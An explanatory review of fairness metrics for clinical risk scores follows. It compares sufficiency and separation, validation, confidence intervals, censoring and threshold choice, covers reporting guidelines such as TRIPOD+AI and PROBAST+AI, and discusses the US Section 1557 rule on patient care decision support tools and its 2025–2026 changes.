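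Clinical researchers have rarely studied the conflicts between fairness criteria, according to Matos and colleagues. Proofs about these conflicts from machine learning would help a hospital write requirements for a vendor. If base rates differ between groups, no realistic test can have both equal error rates and equal positive predictive values, but the conflict may be small. For example, with base rates of 10% and 12%, a test with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both groups has positive predictive values of 31% and 35%, a difference the hospital might accept. The hospital should therefore look up the base rates before deciding what to require.

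Fairness research also pushes developers to justify the outcome they predict. Matos and colleagues suggest choosing a metric by first deciding whether the recorded outcomes are acceptable. They call metrics that rely on those outcomes "bias-preserving", a category that includes every test of sufficiency. If the records reflect unequal care, they suggest considering metrics that ignore outcomes, such as whether a model flags the same share of each group. Using these metrics can do harm where one group really is sicker, because flagging equal shares would leave more of its patients without help. Obermeyer and colleagues found a better solution for care management by predicting a measure closer to illness instead of cost, but this depends on having such a measure.

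### What machine learning gains

Fairness researchers often test a model on held-out records from the dataset they used to train it, a practice clinical researchers call internal validation. A model that is fair by this test may be unfair in another hospital or period, and external validation can reveal this. Whether sufficiency or separation fails depends on how the patients differ.

If a disease becomes more common in group B but looks the same in those who have it, the score distributions for patients with and without the disease each stay the same, so the error rates do not change. But the odds of disease rise at every score. If they double, a score of 10% now corresponds to a risk of about 18% in group B, and sufficiency fails if nothing has changed in group A. If a hospital instead starts to admit older patients from group B, who have the same risk as earlier patients with identical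 readings, a score that correctly gives the risk for each set of readings remains calibrated. But the error rates change because more patients have high scores.

Clinical researchers deal with such changes by updating scores. Chakradeo and colleagues describe SCORE2, which predicts ten-year cardiovascular risk in Europe. Its developers recalibrated by group, dividing the continent into four regions by average risk and calibrating the score for each. Studies in the Netherlands still found that SCORE2 worked less well for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin, so calibrating to a region's average risk did not make the score work equally well for groups within it. Updating also has to continue after a hospital adopts a model. Matos and colleagues warn of "fairness drift", in which performance may decline first for the groups that benefited least at the start.

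Confidence intervals are routine in clinical validation, but most fairness metrics are reported without them. If a model detects 16 of 20 cases in a small group and 1,600 of 2,000 in a large one, its estimated sensitivity is 80% in both. The 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92% in the small group and 78% to 82% in the large one. An auditor who compared only the two estimates would report equal sensitivity, although the model might be missing two fifths of cases in the small group.

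Common fairness metrics also require researchers to know everyone's outcome. Suppose two groups each have a ten-year risk of 10%, with events spread evenly over time. Everyone in group A stays in the study, but half of group B leaves after five years. If researchers count those who left as free of disease, the observed risk is 10% in group A and 7.5% in group B, and a correct score appears to overestimate risk in group B. The Kaplan-Meier method, which Zhang and Weiss used as the basis for their "fair calibration" test, can correct this error. Fairness metrics for incomplete follow-up are still new, and Matos and colleagues advise against using the ones they reviewed until researchers have tested them further.

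Medicine's practice of judging scores by the decisions they support could change fairness research more than any of these methods. Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 performance measures and argue that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to justify using a model. Researchers also have to weigh the consequences of its errors, for example by calculating net benefit. They should choose the threshold based on those consequences too. Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which treats the two as equally important. Van Calster and colleagues think they almost never are in medicine.

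A badly chosen threshold can make a fairness result meaningless. If researchers classified people as high-risk only when their ten-year risk of a heart attack was above 50%, they would flag almost nobody. The false positive rate would be close to zero in every group, so the score would seem fair by that measure even if the rates differed between groups at the threshold doctors use to prescribe statins.

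Matos and colleagues also doubt that equality between groups should always be the aim, and suggest checking whether performance is acceptable in each group. A model with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 in two groups has the same gap as one with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, but a hospital that required at least 0.75 in each group would accept only the first. Such a minimum can be unreasonable when patients in a group have similar risks, because even perfect risk estimates may then produce a low AUC.

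### Terms that mislead

Matos and colleagues' glossary has two entries each for "discrimination", "bias" and "fairness", one statistical and one social. Other terms also have more than one meaning, sometimes within a single field.

| Term | Usual meaning in clinical statistics | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | How well a score ranks patients with the outcome above those without it | Worse treatment of people because of their group |
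| Bias | A systematic difference between predicted and observed values, or a flaw in a study's methods | Consistent disadvantage to a group or person |
| Sufficient | Enough, as in "a sufficient sample" | In fairness research, once the score is known, group membership adds no information about the outcome |
| Calibration | Predicted risks match observed frequencies | In some fairness papers, a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group, even if the number is wrong |
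| Calibration slope | The slope from a logistic regression, which shows whether risks are too extreme or too close together | In some clinical papers, the slope of a straight line through observed and predicted risks, where a value above 1 suggests underprediction |
| Validation | Testing a finished model | In machine learning, often comparing candidate models during development |
| Precision | How narrow an estimate's confidence interval is | In machine learning, positive predictive value |

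High discrimination is desirable in a clinical model, where it means separating patients who will have the outcome from those who won't, but in law discrimination means unfair treatment. The statistical and fairness meanings of "bias" can also conflict. A score that reports half of everyone's true risk is statistically biased but still satisfies sufficiency. The care-management score predicted cost with little statistical bias but put Black patients at a disadvantage.

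"Sufficiency" is the term most likely to mislead a hospital manager, who could easily take "the score satisfies sufficiency" to mean that the score is good enough to use.

### Reporting and appraisal guidelines

TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 update of a 2015 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, expanded to cover machine learning. Under it, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups, and describe anything they did to address fairness. They should also explain why they chose the outcome and state whether they assessed it the same way across sociodemographic groups. Those last two items are directly relevant when the outcome is a proxy or depends on a clinician's decision.

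Chakradeo and colleagues describe fairness reporting as "mandatory" under guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI, but researchers only have to report their findings. Researchers who found that a score predicted half the true risk in one group would comply fully by publishing that result. TRIPOD+AI also lets researchers choose the fairness metric. Matos and colleagues find that TRIPOD+AI and two other guidelines discuss such metrics cautiously and in little detail, and attribute this to researchers' poor understanding of them.

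PROBAST+AI, which followed in 2025, is a tool for reviewing published models. Its questions about a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis help reviewers judge the risk of bias, meaning the risk that flawed methods distorted the results. It does not set a level of subgroup performance that a score must reach, so a careful study showing that a score badly fails sufficiency could still have a low risk of bias.

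### The American rule on decision tools

Reporting guidelines are voluntary, but hospitals must follow federal regulations. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that explicitly applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including printed points charts and machine-learning models.

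The regulation, § 92.210 in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), prohibits hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations from discriminating through their use of these tools. These organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect on 1 May 2025.

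None of these rules requires sufficiency. The duty to identify tools depends on a score's inputs, while sufficiency concerns patients' later outcomes. Hospitals would have to identify PREVENT and the care-management score because they use age, as most clinical scores do, but neither uses race. The last two duties don't cover a model that uses no protected characteristic as an input, however badly calibrated it is, although the general ban still applies. Khor and colleagues' recurrence model would attract attention for using race, even though leaving race out made its predictions worse for Black patients.

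The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to healthcare organisations, explains how the office would judge "reasonable efforts" but prescribes no particular steps. The office would consider an organisation's size and resources, what the vendor has disclosed and whether the organisation has a process for evaluating its tools. It would expect organisations to do less about the use of age, which often has a clinical purpose, than about the use of race.

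The office suggests checking whether a tool's output changes with the patient's recorded race. Any model that leaves out race passes this check, even if the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. The office also suggests replacing the race-adjusted kidney equation with one that does not use race. This change can prevent delays in referral and transplant listing, but it also widens the gap in typical error between Black and other patients, so a hospital that follows the office's advice can move further from sufficiency.

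Another example from the HHS Office for Civil Rights comes much closer to sufficiency. Pulse oximeters, finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, can give readings that are too high in patients of colour, so the same reading can correspond to a lower oxygen level in those patients than in patients with lighter skin. The office suggests training staff to expect the error and to look for other signs of breathing trouble. It also lists audits of tools in real use as one way to reduce risk. A hospital could include calibration by group in such an audit, but the rule does not require this.

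In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down other provisions of the regulation that contains this rule. Those provisions extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include § 92.210, and confirms that the rest remain in force.

Enforcement is less certain. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 relies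 on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination and some of its enforcement procedures, so the change could affect how officials apply § 92.210. The change matters for calibration because developers seldom intend a score to be wrong for one group.

Hospitals also need information from vendors to check the scores they buy. HHS (2023) introduced transparency requirements for predictive algorithms in certified health software, which supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals. The requirements were meant to give clinicians basic facts for assessing an algorithm's fairness and validity. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme, proposed removing all of these "model card" requirements. It finalised a much reduced version of the proposal in October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification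 requirements*, reports that the final rule keeps most of the original objectives but stops short of the planned overhaul, so the proposal is not a reliable guide to which requirements were kept. Even without a model card, a hospital can test a score for sufficiency if it has kept the scores, knows what later happened to the patients and has enough patients in each group.
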